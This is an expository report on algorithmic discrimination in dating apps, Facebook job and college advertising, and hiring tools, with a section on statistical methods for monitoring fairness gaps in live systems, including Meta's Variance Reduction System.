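The second rule counts the viewers' preference twice, once in what the app shows and once in what people like, even though it appears to reproduce that preference faithfully. A profile that is a fifth less popular also gets a fifth less exposure, so it ends up with over a third fewer likes. Retraining on total likes widens the gap again. Of these rules, only equal exposure passes the preference on at its original size.

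Equal exposure, usually called demographic parity, is the simplest measure that de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider. They object that it can reduce the total number of matches and produce false alarms. For example, if members of one group tend to find a partner on the first date and leave, the app will show that group less without harming anyone.

Conditional demographic parity avoids this by comparing only people who are alike in some respect, such as how active they are. But people may become inactive because the app hardly ever shows them, and then the comparison hides the harm. A third measure, equity, corresponds to the second row of the table, with popularity as the measure of merit. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find it a poor fit for dating because it implies that some ethnic groups deserve more attention than others. Causal measures again require someone to decide which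 paths from ethnicity to exposure are acceptable.

The same difficulty arises in hiring. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study that the Institute commissioned, gives the example of a tool that selects 60 percent of male applicants and 33 percent of female ones. Among applicants with little experience, it selects 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Among those with a lot, it selects 80 percent of both. These rates imply that half the men but only about 6 percent of the women have a lot of experience. By Kitagawa's method, this difference in experience accounts for about 20 of the 27 percentage points between the overall rates. Whether that justifies the gap depends on whether the job needs the experience and why fewer women have it. Weerts stresses that a dataset alone can't show whether such a link reflects existing inequality or a poor choice of what to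 measure, and that no metric can replace a court's judgement of the context.

All these measures require data on ethnicity, which European data protection law generally forbids companies like Breeze to process. Users could consent, but those who do may not be typical of all users. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems, but its list of those systems doesn't include dating apps.

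De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore suggest reducing popularity bias, which an app can do without knowing anyone's ethnicity. It could give priority to people with a low estimated chance of a match, or make every suggestion mutual, so that anyone who receives ten suggestions is also suggested to ten people. In the example above, either change would move the app from the second row towards the first. Researchers have yet to show that reducing popularity bias reduces discrimination on a dating app. Some barriers may also lie outside the algorithm. Breeze used to arrange dates only in bars, which may have put off some Muslims. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that Breeze's developers are taking action but gives no results.

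### Facebook's job adverts

The campaign group Global Witness placed adverts for real jobs on Facebook in the Netherlands, France and four other countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the audience was 90.9 percent men for jobs such as mechanic and 78.6 percent women for jobs such as preschool teacher. The most lopsided audiences reported in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta* were 97 percent women for receptionist adverts and 96 percent men for mechanic adverts.

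Like the audits of lumber and cashier adverts, these figures don't separate interest from delivery, but they do show how large the difference in interest would have to be for a defence based on it to succeed. If equal numbers of men and women were available and Facebook had delivered the adverts in proportion to interest, an audience that was 96 percent men would mean that men were 24 times as likely as women to respond.

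Under European equality law, the complainant has to establish only facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant then has to disprove it. In February 2025 the Dutch Institute held that Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had failed to rebut it. Meta accepted that gender could be among the algorithm's inputs but, according to MediaLaws, did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute reasoned that an algorithm that learns from clicks can reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, says the Institute found that Meta has a duty of care to investigate how far stereotyping occurs in its advertising algorithm and to take measures to neutralise it.

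It is sensible to place the burden on Meta because only Meta can run the randomised test that would separate users' interests from the effects of its delivery. The burden can also be met. In October 2023 the Institute considered a dark-skinned student's complaint that exam-monitoring software had failed to recognise her face. Her university rebutted the presumption by proving that the software had not disadvantaged her more than light-skinned students.

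The idea that a platform must check its own output is older than these algorithms. Duijst (2022), in a presentation for the Institute, cites a 2005 opinion that a job site can't escape responsibility for discriminatory vacancies by pointing to their large number or the speed of the medium.

MediaLaws quotes Meta's public defence that it doesn't allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. That defence doesn't address the Institute's finding, which concerned who within the target audience was shown the adverts. Only Meta controls that.

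France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It found indirect discrimination by sex, recommended that Meta make the delivery of job adverts non-discriminatory, and gave the company three months to report its measures. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said. Global Witness and its French partners said that this appeared to be the first such finding by a European regulator, although Global Witness had obtained the Dutch opinion eight months earlier.

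The French deadline passed in January 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has changed its delivery in response to either body. The Dutch opinion is not binding, although some news reports called it an order, and the French decision consists of recommendations.

The classification of the French case is also debatable. According to the translation in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", which sounds much like direct discrimination. The Dutch Institute had cleared Breeze of direct discrimination because its algorithm had no data on ethnicity, but Meta accepted that its algorithm might use gender. If the case had been classed as direct discrimination, Meta would have had little room to defend itself by arguing that its adverts were relevant, because European law almost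 never allows a company to justify direct discrimination.

### College adverts in Washington

In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges racial discrimination in access to higher education. Imana and colleagues' audit similarly found that Meta shows for-profit college adverts disproportionately to Black users and public college adverts disproportionately to White users.

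The organisation claims that the steering denies Black users equal enjoyment of a service, and so breaks the District's Human Rights Act and therefore its consumer protection law. It also claims that Meta deceives users by telling them it selects adverts for their relevance and value, without mentioning that it relies partly on race. The organisation thus treats Meta's usual defence, that it selects adverts for relevance, as part of the alleged deception.

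In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025) summarises that defence as the claim that people get the adverts most relevant to them and any discrepancies even out at scale. Brody formerly led the legal team that developed the case, so this is an opponent's summary. Meta's arguments in court were more technical. It said the complaint did not adequately allege either intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact, the American term for a neutral practice that falls harder on one group. It also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for other people's content.

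Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected these arguments in July 2025 in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). She held that the alleged harm came from Meta's own steering, not the content of the adverts, so Section 230 did not justify dismissing the case. The disparate impact claim required the plaintiff to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity, and pointing to the delivery algorithm was enough.

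At this stage a judge must assume that the allegations are true, so the order doesn't decide whether Meta discriminates. It also doesn't examine whether relevance could justify a disparity. Brody writes that the court held the conduct to be "archetypal" discrimination, but the judge used that word for the conduct as alleged.

A week later, in a different case against Facebook, the District's appeals court ruled that plaintiffs need only show that an unintentional misrepresentation is more likely than not (Bloomberg Law, *DC Gets Facebook User Data Deception Lawsuit Revived on Appeal*, 2025). This should make the deception claim easier to win. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing, and the allegations remain unproven. Section 230 could come up again on appeal, though perhaps not until the case ends. In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to hear Meta's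 Section 230 arguments before the end of another case, according to the digital rights group EPIC (2026), but that ruling doesn't bind the District's courts.

### What counts as a justification

Under the European test of justification, a practice must serve a legitimate aim, be an appropriate way to achieve that aim, and be necessary. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius apply this test to Breeze. Finding people suitable dates is probably a legitimate aim, and the algorithm is appropriate if it produces more matches than random suggestions do. Necessity is harder to establish, because the company has to consider whether another feasible method would do less harm and whether the remaining harm is proportionate to the benefit.

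The second part compares the algorithm with random order, which it has to beat to count as appropriate. The third compares it with the best available alternative, and it has to withstand that comparison to count as necessary. In the earlier example, showing profiles in proportion to their popularity produces 36.4 likes for every 200 showings, compared with 36 under equal exposure. Likes rise by 1 percent overall, but dark-skinned users lose 11 percent of theirs. It would be difficult to call that necessary. An algorithm that learned each person's individual tastes would probably gain far more over equal exposure, so it would be easier to justify. The law doesn't specify how large an overall gain has to be to justify a given loss to one group, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that anyone could set a general rule.

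A company also has to understand its system well enough to defend it. The Institute's factsheet for employers, *Wat is nodig om discriminatie door algoritmes bij werving en selectie te voorkomen?*, says that employers can justify indirect discrimination by an algorithm only if they can explain the algorithm. Breeze had told the Institute that it didn't know exactly how its algorithm calculated the chance of a match.

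American federal employment law divides the work differently:

| Step | European equality law | US disparate-impact law in employment |
|---|---|---|
| First | The complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination | The plaintiff proves that a specific practice causes a disparity |
| Second | The defendant disproves it, or shows a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and a business necessity |
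| Less harmful alternatives | Part of the defendant's case for necessity | The plaintiff has to show that one exists |

American plaintiffs have to prove more, such as that an algorithm caused a disparity or that another algorithm would do less harm. These are the hardest things for outsiders to prove without the platform's data.

The federal government has also made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, under an executive order President Trump signed in April 2025. The order can't repeal the test that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, so individuals can still sue, but they can no longer count on an agency to investigate for them. It is unclear what will happen to complaints filed with the federal employment commission, such as the one in Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination* (2022). Brody argues that state consumer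 protection law can make up for the weaker federal enforcement, partly because an unfair trade practice has a different legal test. The Washington case relies on local law, so the executive order doesn't affect it directly.

### The case for giving people what they choose

The best argument for the platforms starts from the fact that they learn from lawful choices. A woman may ignore every advert for mechanics, and a dater may turn down anyone for any reason. A system that predicts those choices accurately saves people time and shows them things they are more likely to use. Equal exposure would show people more adverts they don't want and bring some daters more rejections. It would also require somebody to decide which tastes need correcting.

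This argument is weaker for dating apps, because the users who lose exposure, such as dark-skinned users, are not the ones whose preferences the app is serving. European law has long barred companies from passing on their customers' prejudices in hiring. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, the director of a Belgian firm that installed doors said publicly that it would not recruit immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes, and the European Court of Justice treated this as direct discrimination. Choosing a partner is much more personal than choosing who installs a door, so the Institute had good reason to place the duty on the app and not on its users.

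The argument that a platform is passing on its users' preferences is strongest for job adverts, because the woman whose tastes the platform predicts is also the one who misses the advert. Brody answers it with the Supreme Court's railway segregation cases. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), the Court rejected the claim that low demand from Black passengers justified unequal service. It reasoned that average figures do nothing for someone who has been turned away, even if most similar passengers get served. When the invented job site cut women's engineering adverts from 50 to 40, the average woman sent 0.8 fewer applications. That loss fell on the women who would have applied, and other women's lack of interest is a poor reason to withhold the adverts from them.

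The railway answer works against predictions based on a group, but it has less force when a platform relies on someone's own record. If a woman has seen 50 engineering adverts and ignored them all, a site that then shows her fewer is treating her as an individual. But the same site might stop showing them to another woman after two, or never show her any, and her record would also contain no sign of interest. The defence therefore depends on whether people had a real chance to respond.

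## Statistical tests that watch a running system

An operator who suspects that a gap is growing has to decide when to test for it. Early on there is little data, so chance can hide a real gap or make one appear where there is none. Waiting for more data makes the result clearer but gives a real gap time to do more harm. A monitor is a program that reads a running system's records and continually updates an estimate of the gap and its uncertainty.

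Suppose the invented job site puts an engineering advert at the top of the page for about half of its users. To detect a gap between men and women in that share, it needs roughly this many people:

people needed in each group = 3.92 ÷ gap²

The formula gives the sample size needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the stated size, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,570 men and 1,570 women, a 2-point gap about 9,800 of each, and a 1-point gap about 39,200 of each.

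Suppose the gap starts at 1 point and grows by 10% in every retraining round, and that 2,000 new men and 2,000 new women use the site in each round. If the operator pools the data from all rounds, a test first has an 80% chance of detecting the gap after nine rounds, when the gap has reached 2.1 points. A site with a quarter as many users would need 16 rounds, and by then the gap would be 4.2 points.

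### Looking more than once

Those figures assume one test, run at a time fixed in advance. Nobody knows the right time, but testing every week until a result is significant makes false alarms much more likely. On a site with no gap, a 5 percent test on each week's new users has a 93 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. If every test uses all the data so far, that chance grows more slowly, to about 19 percent after ten tests and 25 percent after twenty, but a false alarm is still certain eventually if testing never stops.

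A simple correction halves the permitted error rate with each test. By the tenth test the rate is 0.005 percent, so a gap that starts late is very hard to detect.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a different kind of test. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system treats the two groups differently. Before looking at each pair of users, one man and one woman, the gambler chooses a stake. Then:

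new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × (man's result − woman's result))

A person's result is 1 if an engineering advert is at the top of their page and 0 if not. With a stake of 0.1, the gambler gains 10 percent when only the man gets the advert, loses 10 percent when only the woman does, and otherwise breaks even. A negative stake reverses the gains and losses.

If men and women have the same chance of getting the advert, the gambler can't expect to profit from any stake. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check the gambler's wealth after every pair, for years, and raise an alarm at $20 with a total false alarm risk of at most 5 percent. If the chances differ, the gambler's wealth tends to grow. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that sets each stake from past results and never risks more than half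 the gambler's wealth.

A gambler who already knew the size and direction of the gap would need about 1,200 pairs on average to reach $20 if the gap were 5 points, and about 7,500 if it were 2 points. A real monitor needs more pairs because it has to estimate the right stake. Chugg and colleagues prove that the average wait grows roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ gap², but the constants in their proof give an upper bound of about 456,000 pairs for a 5-point gap. That bound is too loose for planning, so an operator would do better to simulate the test on the site's own records.

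In experiments on credit, census and health insurance data, the betting test usually raised the alarm sooner than repeated conventional tests with a similar false alarm rate. Chugg and colleagues also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, as could happen in a bad retraining round. The betting test's false alarm rate stayed within its limit, while even the corrected conventional tests sometimes exceeded theirs.

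Men and women may want somewhat different things, so a preference system shouldn't be required to have a gap of exactly zero. The betting test can allow a tolerance, and the time to detect a gap then depends on how far the gap exceeds it. Raising the tolerance from zero to 3 points makes a 5-point gap take roughly six times as long to detect, about as long as a 2-point gap takes with no tolerance. The tolerance should come from the gap under a reference system. If the operator sets it at the site's current gap, the test won't flag any bias that already contributes to that gap.

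An outside auditor can also stop testing as soon as there is enough evidence. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor queries a model on cases from a fixed pool, one at a time. Because the pool is fixed, this method could detect a change in the model but not a change in who uses it.

### A margin of error that always holds

An operator usually wants to know how large the gap is as well as whether it exists. A confidence sequence is a series of margins of error that, with a stated probability, are all correct at once, however often anyone looks. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give formulas for a rate that doesn't change over time. For one group's rate, at 95 percent confidence, they give these margins:

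| People seen | Margin for a single look | Margin for continuous checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |
| 100,000 | ±0.4 points | ±1.0 point |

Continuous checking more than doubles the margin, so it takes about five times as many people to get the same precision.

### A monitor for averages that move

Some decisions change the quantity the operator wants to measure. When a bank lends to people, their repayments and defaults change their credit scores, so last year's scores no longer describe the group. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) designed a monitor for this situation in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*.

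At each step, the monitor reads one applicant's group, credit score, loan decision and repayment. It also needs a change function, which gives each event's effect on the group's average score. In the paper's example, a repayment raises the borrower's score by 1 and a default lowers it by 1, except at the ends of the scale, so the average for a group of N people moves by 1/N. A refused loan leaves the average unchanged.

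Suppose a group has ten members, the first three applicants have scores of 5, 7 and 3, and the first two repay their loans. Each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1. The monitor subtracts the earlier changes from each score, which gives 5, 6.9 and 2.8. Their mean, 4.9, estimates the group's average at the start. Adding back the two changes gives 5.1, the estimated average when the third person applies. The monitor does the same for the other group, and the difference between the two estimates is the gap.

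Ordinary margins of error assume independent observations, but here each repayment affects the scores that the monitor sees later. Henzinger and colleagues get round this by looking at how far each score differs from the average that the history predicts. These differences average zero whatever happened before, so their running total is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. A standard inequality limits how far a martingale is likely to wander, and for credit scores it gives:

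margin for one group = √(2 × σ² × ln(2/δ) ÷ number of people seen)

Here δ is the allowed chance of error and σ reflects the spread of the scores. For scores from 0 to 10 and 10,000 people from each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is about ±0.6. Henzinger and colleagues set σ to the full range of the scores, although half the range is enough and would halve the margin.

In simulations, where the true gap was known, the monitor tracked it correctly for two banks. One bank maximised its profit, while the other also tried to approve equal shares of the people in each group who would repay. In the long run the profit-maximising bank was the fairer of the two, which a check of approval rates alone would have missed. Equal approval rates can backfire if they lead a bank to lend to more people who then default, because each default lowers the group's average.

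In the other simulation, an agency divided its attention among five or ten places. Incidents became rarer in the places it watched and more common in those it ignored. The monitor correctly estimated how much the share of incidents that the agency discovered differed between two places. However, the monitor received the true number of incidents in both places, including the ones the agency had missed, and a police force has no such record.

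The change function is an even stronger assumption. The job site would have to know how much each engineering advert changes women's average interest in engineering, which is close to what the operator is trying to find out. If an average drifts steadily and the change function captures only half of each change, the monitor reports three quarters of the drift. Without a change function, the monitor is a running average and reports half the drift. The stated margin doesn't include this error because it is calculated as if the function were right. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and leave relaxing it to future work.

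Their guarantee also applies to each moment separately. Cano and colleagues point out that such a monitor will almost surely be wrong at some point in an endless run. An operator who raises an alarm the first time the margin excludes zero therefore still faces the problem of repeated looks.

### Level, trend and loop gain

An operator can monitor the size of a gap, its trend across retraining rounds, or the loop gain, which is the factor by which each round multiplies the gap. These need very different amounts of data. Suppose 10,000 new men and 10,000 new women use the job site in each of ten rounds. A single test at the end has an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.6 points. A test for a trend has the same chance only if the gap rises by about 0.2 points per round, or about 2 points from the first round to the last.

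The loop gain is far harder to estimate. In the earlier example, gaps of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.785 points gave a loop gain of 0.9. With 10,000 people in each group, every measured gap has a standard error of 0.7 points, so rises of 0.15 and 0.135 points can't be distinguished from noise. To estimate the loop gain from those three rounds with a margin of ±0.1, the site would need about 480 million men and 480 million women per round. Using more rounds would help, but only if nothing else changed in the meantime. None of the monitors described here estimates the loop gain, and for most operators it is more realistic to estimate the level and the trend.

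The level can mean the current rate or the average over the whole run, and Cano and colleagues distinguish the two. If a gap is zero for 90 rounds and then 10 points for the next 10, the average over the whole run is 1 point. An average over the last few rounds would react faster, but its margin of error would be wider because it would use less data.

No monitor can predict the long-run size of a gap without assumptions about how the system changes. Cano and colleagues give the example of a coin that has always landed on tails. It might keep doing so forever or land only on heads from tomorrow, and the record so far is consistent with both. A monitor that assumes a constant rate can also be wrong when the system changes slowly. If the job site favours men for months and then women for months, the monitor can report a lasting gap with high confidence even though the long-run gap is zero.

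Monitoring only the trend misses gaps that early chance events have made permanent. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes two coins, one that lands on heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands on tails 90 percent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. Before the pick, heads and tails are equally likely, so the process looks fair on average. But every run is heavily biased, and the bias shows no trend because it never changes.

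When two areas have equal crime rates, the urn model of patrols still largely settles into a steady gap between them, so a monitor that starts after the early rounds finds no trend. The monitors that Henzinger and colleagues designed in 2025 also assume that the system's rules stay fixed, but retraining would usually change them.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Measuring what the job site shows each user gives an earlier warning than measuring success at work. The site can record what it shows immediately, but it may take six months to find out whether someone hired through the site is doing well. If the site retrains every month and the loop gain is 1.1, a gap grows by 77 percent before the first job results arrive.

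Some of the outcomes needed to check a model are never observed. For example, a hospital model may predict which patients would develop septic shock without extra treatment. If doctors then treat the patients at highest risk, nobody learns what would have happened to them otherwise. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, ask when a hospital can judge such a model using only untreated patients. The model's overall error rate among these patients is misleading because most of them are low-risk and the mix of risk levels changes as doctors' trust in the model changes.

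Comparing patients with the same predicted risk can avoid this problem. If the model is right, about 20 percent of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent should fall ill, however many such patients there are. This holds if doctors decide whom to treat using only information that the monitor also has. If they use other information, the hospital can still detect a change as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

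The monitor is a version of the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart from industrial quality control. It adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent. When the model then became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer, because few of those patients were left in the data.

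Retraining also delayed the alarm. After a large change in patients' risks, the median delay was 80 observations. After a small change, fewer than half the runs raised an alarm, because the model had often adapted first. Retraining repairs the hospital's model, but on the job site it may widen the gap even while the model keeps fitting its latest data. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same outcomes for retraining and monitoring, because this can invalidate the test.

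### Decisions that change the outcomes

A system's decisions can also make correct predictions look wrong. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues study a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors who see a high risk may arrange a follow-up appointment, which can prevent the predicted return.

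Follow-up care can make a model appear more accurate for one group than another when it is equally accurate for both. Suppose the model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, all with a 60 percent risk of returning to hospital, and a follow-up appointment halves that risk. If 80 patients in one group and 40 in the other get an appointment, 36 and 48 of them return. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes will report that the model is right 36 percent of the time for the first group and 48 percent for the second. If the appointments were unrelated to risk, comparing only the patients without one removes the error, since 12 of 20 and 36 of 60 return, which is 60 percent in both groups.

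Feng and colleagues compared a naive monitor of this kind with six that correct for treatment. In their simulations, the model became less accurate after 500 patients, either for everyone or for a subgroup. The naive monitor detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, but was among the slowest in other cases. Its speed when everyone was affected was partly because its measure had already dropped when doctors started using the model.

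The most powerful corrected monitor checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup. It can be used without knowing each patient's chance of treatment, but it may raise an alarm over a problem that affects very few people. The other corrected monitors tracked how often predictions came true, either overall or by subgroup. Randomly assigning follow-ups sped up detection only when the change involved patients who received a follow-up, because it produced more data about them and less about other patients.

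A recommender judged by clicks has the reverse problem, because its predictions tend to be self-fulfilling, so they look better than they are.

### Many groups at once

Dividing users by sex, age and ethnicity can easily produce 20 subgroups. If the operator tests each one at the 5 percent level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent, even if the operator checks the data only once.

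Chugg and colleagues suggest putting the groups in order and comparing each one with the next. That takes 19 bets for 20 groups, and the alarm threshold for each bet rises from $20 to $380. Because the gambler's wealth grows exponentially when there is a gap, reaching $380 takes only about twice as long as reaching $20. However, if the groups' rates rise in steps of 1 point, the first and last groups differ by 19 points while no neighbours differ by more than 1. Comparing all 190 pairs raises the threshold to $3,800, so detecting any given gap takes nearly three times as long as with a $20 threshold. Even so, comparing all pairs would detect the 19-point gap far sooner than comparing neighbours would detect a 1-point gap.

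No choice of threshold can make up for too little data in a small subgroup. If a subgroup has 50 people and the comparison group is very large, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in their rates only when the gap is about 20 percentage points. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the range where data are too scarce to reject fairness a "no-power zone". Ferrara also warns that fixed cut-offs, which ignore sample size, produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Reporting the smallest detectable gap for each subgroup would keep readers from taking the absence of a detected disparity as evidence of fairness.

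### What an alarm establishes

An alarm is evidence that a gap has appeared or changed, but it doesn't show why. The betting test responds the same way to a retrained model, a new mix of users or a fault in the logs. Feng and colleagues assume a quality assurance team will investigate the possible causes of each alarm before anyone corrects the model.

An operator with a random holdout group like Twitter's can instead track the difference between the gap among ordinary users and the gap in the holdout group. An alarm then points to the deployed system rather than to a change in what people want, unless the system also reaches the holdout group indirectly, as Twitter's did through retweets.

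Using a holdout group requires a much larger site. To detect a system-induced disparity of 2 points with a single test, at the same error rates as before, the holdout group needs about 9,900 men and 9,900 women. If it contains 1 percent of users, the site needs about 990,000 of each. A smaller site could hold out a larger share of users, collect data for longer or settle for detecting only larger gaps.

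## Monitoring a live system: what it needs and what has been tried

To monitor a live system, an operator must keep the records that statistical tests need, and somebody must be able to act on an alarm. The fullest public example of a company doing both is Meta's Variance Reduction System, which measures how unevenly a housing advert reaches different groups and adjusts its delivery while it is running.

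### How Meta's system works

In June 2022 the United States government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its algorithms for choosing who sees housing adverts relied partly on protected characteristics such as race and sex. Meta settled immediately. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the company paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the system's launch for housing adverts and a later extension to job and credit adverts.

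The system compares an advert's actual audience with its eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta in the last 30 days. For each group, it calculates:

eligible ratio = the group's share of all adverts shown to the eligible audience in the last 30 days

delivery ratio = the group's share of the times Meta showed this advert

variance = ½ × the sum, over the groups, of the distance between the two ratios

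This "variance" is the share of showings that would have to move between groups to match their eligible ratios, not the usual statistical variance. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but men get 40 percent of the showings and women 60 percent. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men.

Meta makes the correction in the auction that decides which advert a person sees. An advert's total value is its bid multiplied by the predicted chance that the viewer will act on it, plus a quality score. With a bid of $2, a predicted chance of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02, an advert has a total value of 0.12 and loses to a rival with 0.13. If the system raises the bid by a fifth, to $2.40, the total value rises to 0.14 and the advert wins.

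The part of the system that chooses these adjustments receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's gender or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to help. Baumann points out that, if it succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used gender and race directly.

The settlement allows some adverts to miss the mark. It sets coverage targets, which are minimum shares of housing adverts whose variance must stay below 10 or 5 percent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports these results for May to August 2024:

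| Variance limit | Target, adverts shown at least 300 times | Result | Target, adverts shown over 1,000 times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Its figures matched Meta's exactly. However, Meta gave it only totals for each advert, so it could check the arithmetic but had little means of checking the totals themselves. Guidehouse also tested the method on artificial data and found that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be about a user's race before counting that user in a group. Meta uses a threshold of 50 percent, which Guidehouse accepted as standard practice.

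### A test from outside

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* tested the system with 36 pairs of identical adverts, each run for one day on a $20 budget. The researchers declared one advert in each pair to be for housing, which switched the correction on. None of the adverts was actually for housing, because the other advert in each pair had to run without the label, and Meta may reject housing adverts that lack it.

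The correction reduced the variance by race from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 pairs that measured it, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. Delivery by gender was already fairly even. Outsiders can't see the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery of the corrected adverts. This method makes the system look better, because corrected adverts are bound to lie close to their own average. The estimate was 58 percent White, although the researchers had targeted equal numbers of Black and White people. But they show that differences in how often Meta matched people on their lists to real accounts can explain this imbalance, so the improvement is probably real.

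The corrected adverts reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02 percent. Both adverts in a pair had the same budget, so these figures measure the same effect. In six of the pairs, the advert was for a hair product that the researchers expected to reach mostly Black women. In four of those six, the corrected advert reached fewer people in both of the groups they compared. This is levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The settlement permits it because the variance depends only on shares.

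The researchers also tried dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of cases, this reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, at a lower cost per person. The extra cost therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from the goal of equal delivery. American advertisers can't split housing, job or credit adverts this way because platforms don't let them target those adverts by group, but Meta could do it for them. The trials were small and used voters from one state, so the savings could differ for a large campaign.

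Meta's voluntary extension to job and credit adverts worked less well. When the researchers declared the hair advert to be for housing, 43 to 44 percent of its showings went to Black users. When they declared it to be for jobs or credit, 55 to 60 percent did, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without any correction. The researchers tested only one advert, on three audiences, but the results suggest that Meta applies a looser standard where no court has set targets.

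### What the variance can't show

The hair advert also shows that the system removes skew whatever its cause. If Black women really are more interested in the product, the uncorrected skew is partly a preference-driven disparity, and the correction removes that part along with anything the algorithm added. There is a good case for doing this with housing adverts, because skew can keep people who would have wanted a flat from seeing it. But low variance after the correction doesn't show what caused the original skew.

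It also doesn't show whether the underlying problem is growing. If Meta's predictions became more skewed with each retraining round, the system could adjust the bids more strongly and keep the variance constant. To detect growth, an operator therefore has to record the size of the correction as well as the result. Neither advertisers nor Guidehouse receives that information.

The variance also cannot detect people leaving. The eligible ratio covers only people who have recently seen adverts on Meta, so if one group gradually stopped using Facebook, its eligible ratio and its delivery ratio could fall together, keeping the variance at zero.

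The settlement's method has two further gaps. It counts showings rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance. It also counts every advert equally, whatever its size. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of showings. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could leave the largest 19 percent uncorrected and still meet the 81 percent target for race. There is no evidence that it does, but the reports would not reveal it if it did.

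The U.S. Department of Justice said in 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. It is unclear what has happened since. *Into the Unknown* (May 2026) describes the system as still running, but neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether it would continue without court oversight. The department's case page lists no reviewer's report after December 2024.

### A gap that disappears in the total

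A monitor can also fail by combining decisions that the operator should examine separately. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that asks applicants to play online games and recommends some applicants based on how they play.

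American guidelines on job discrimination use an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

A ratio below 0.8 between two groups' recommendation rates is evidence of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group had a ratio below 0.8.

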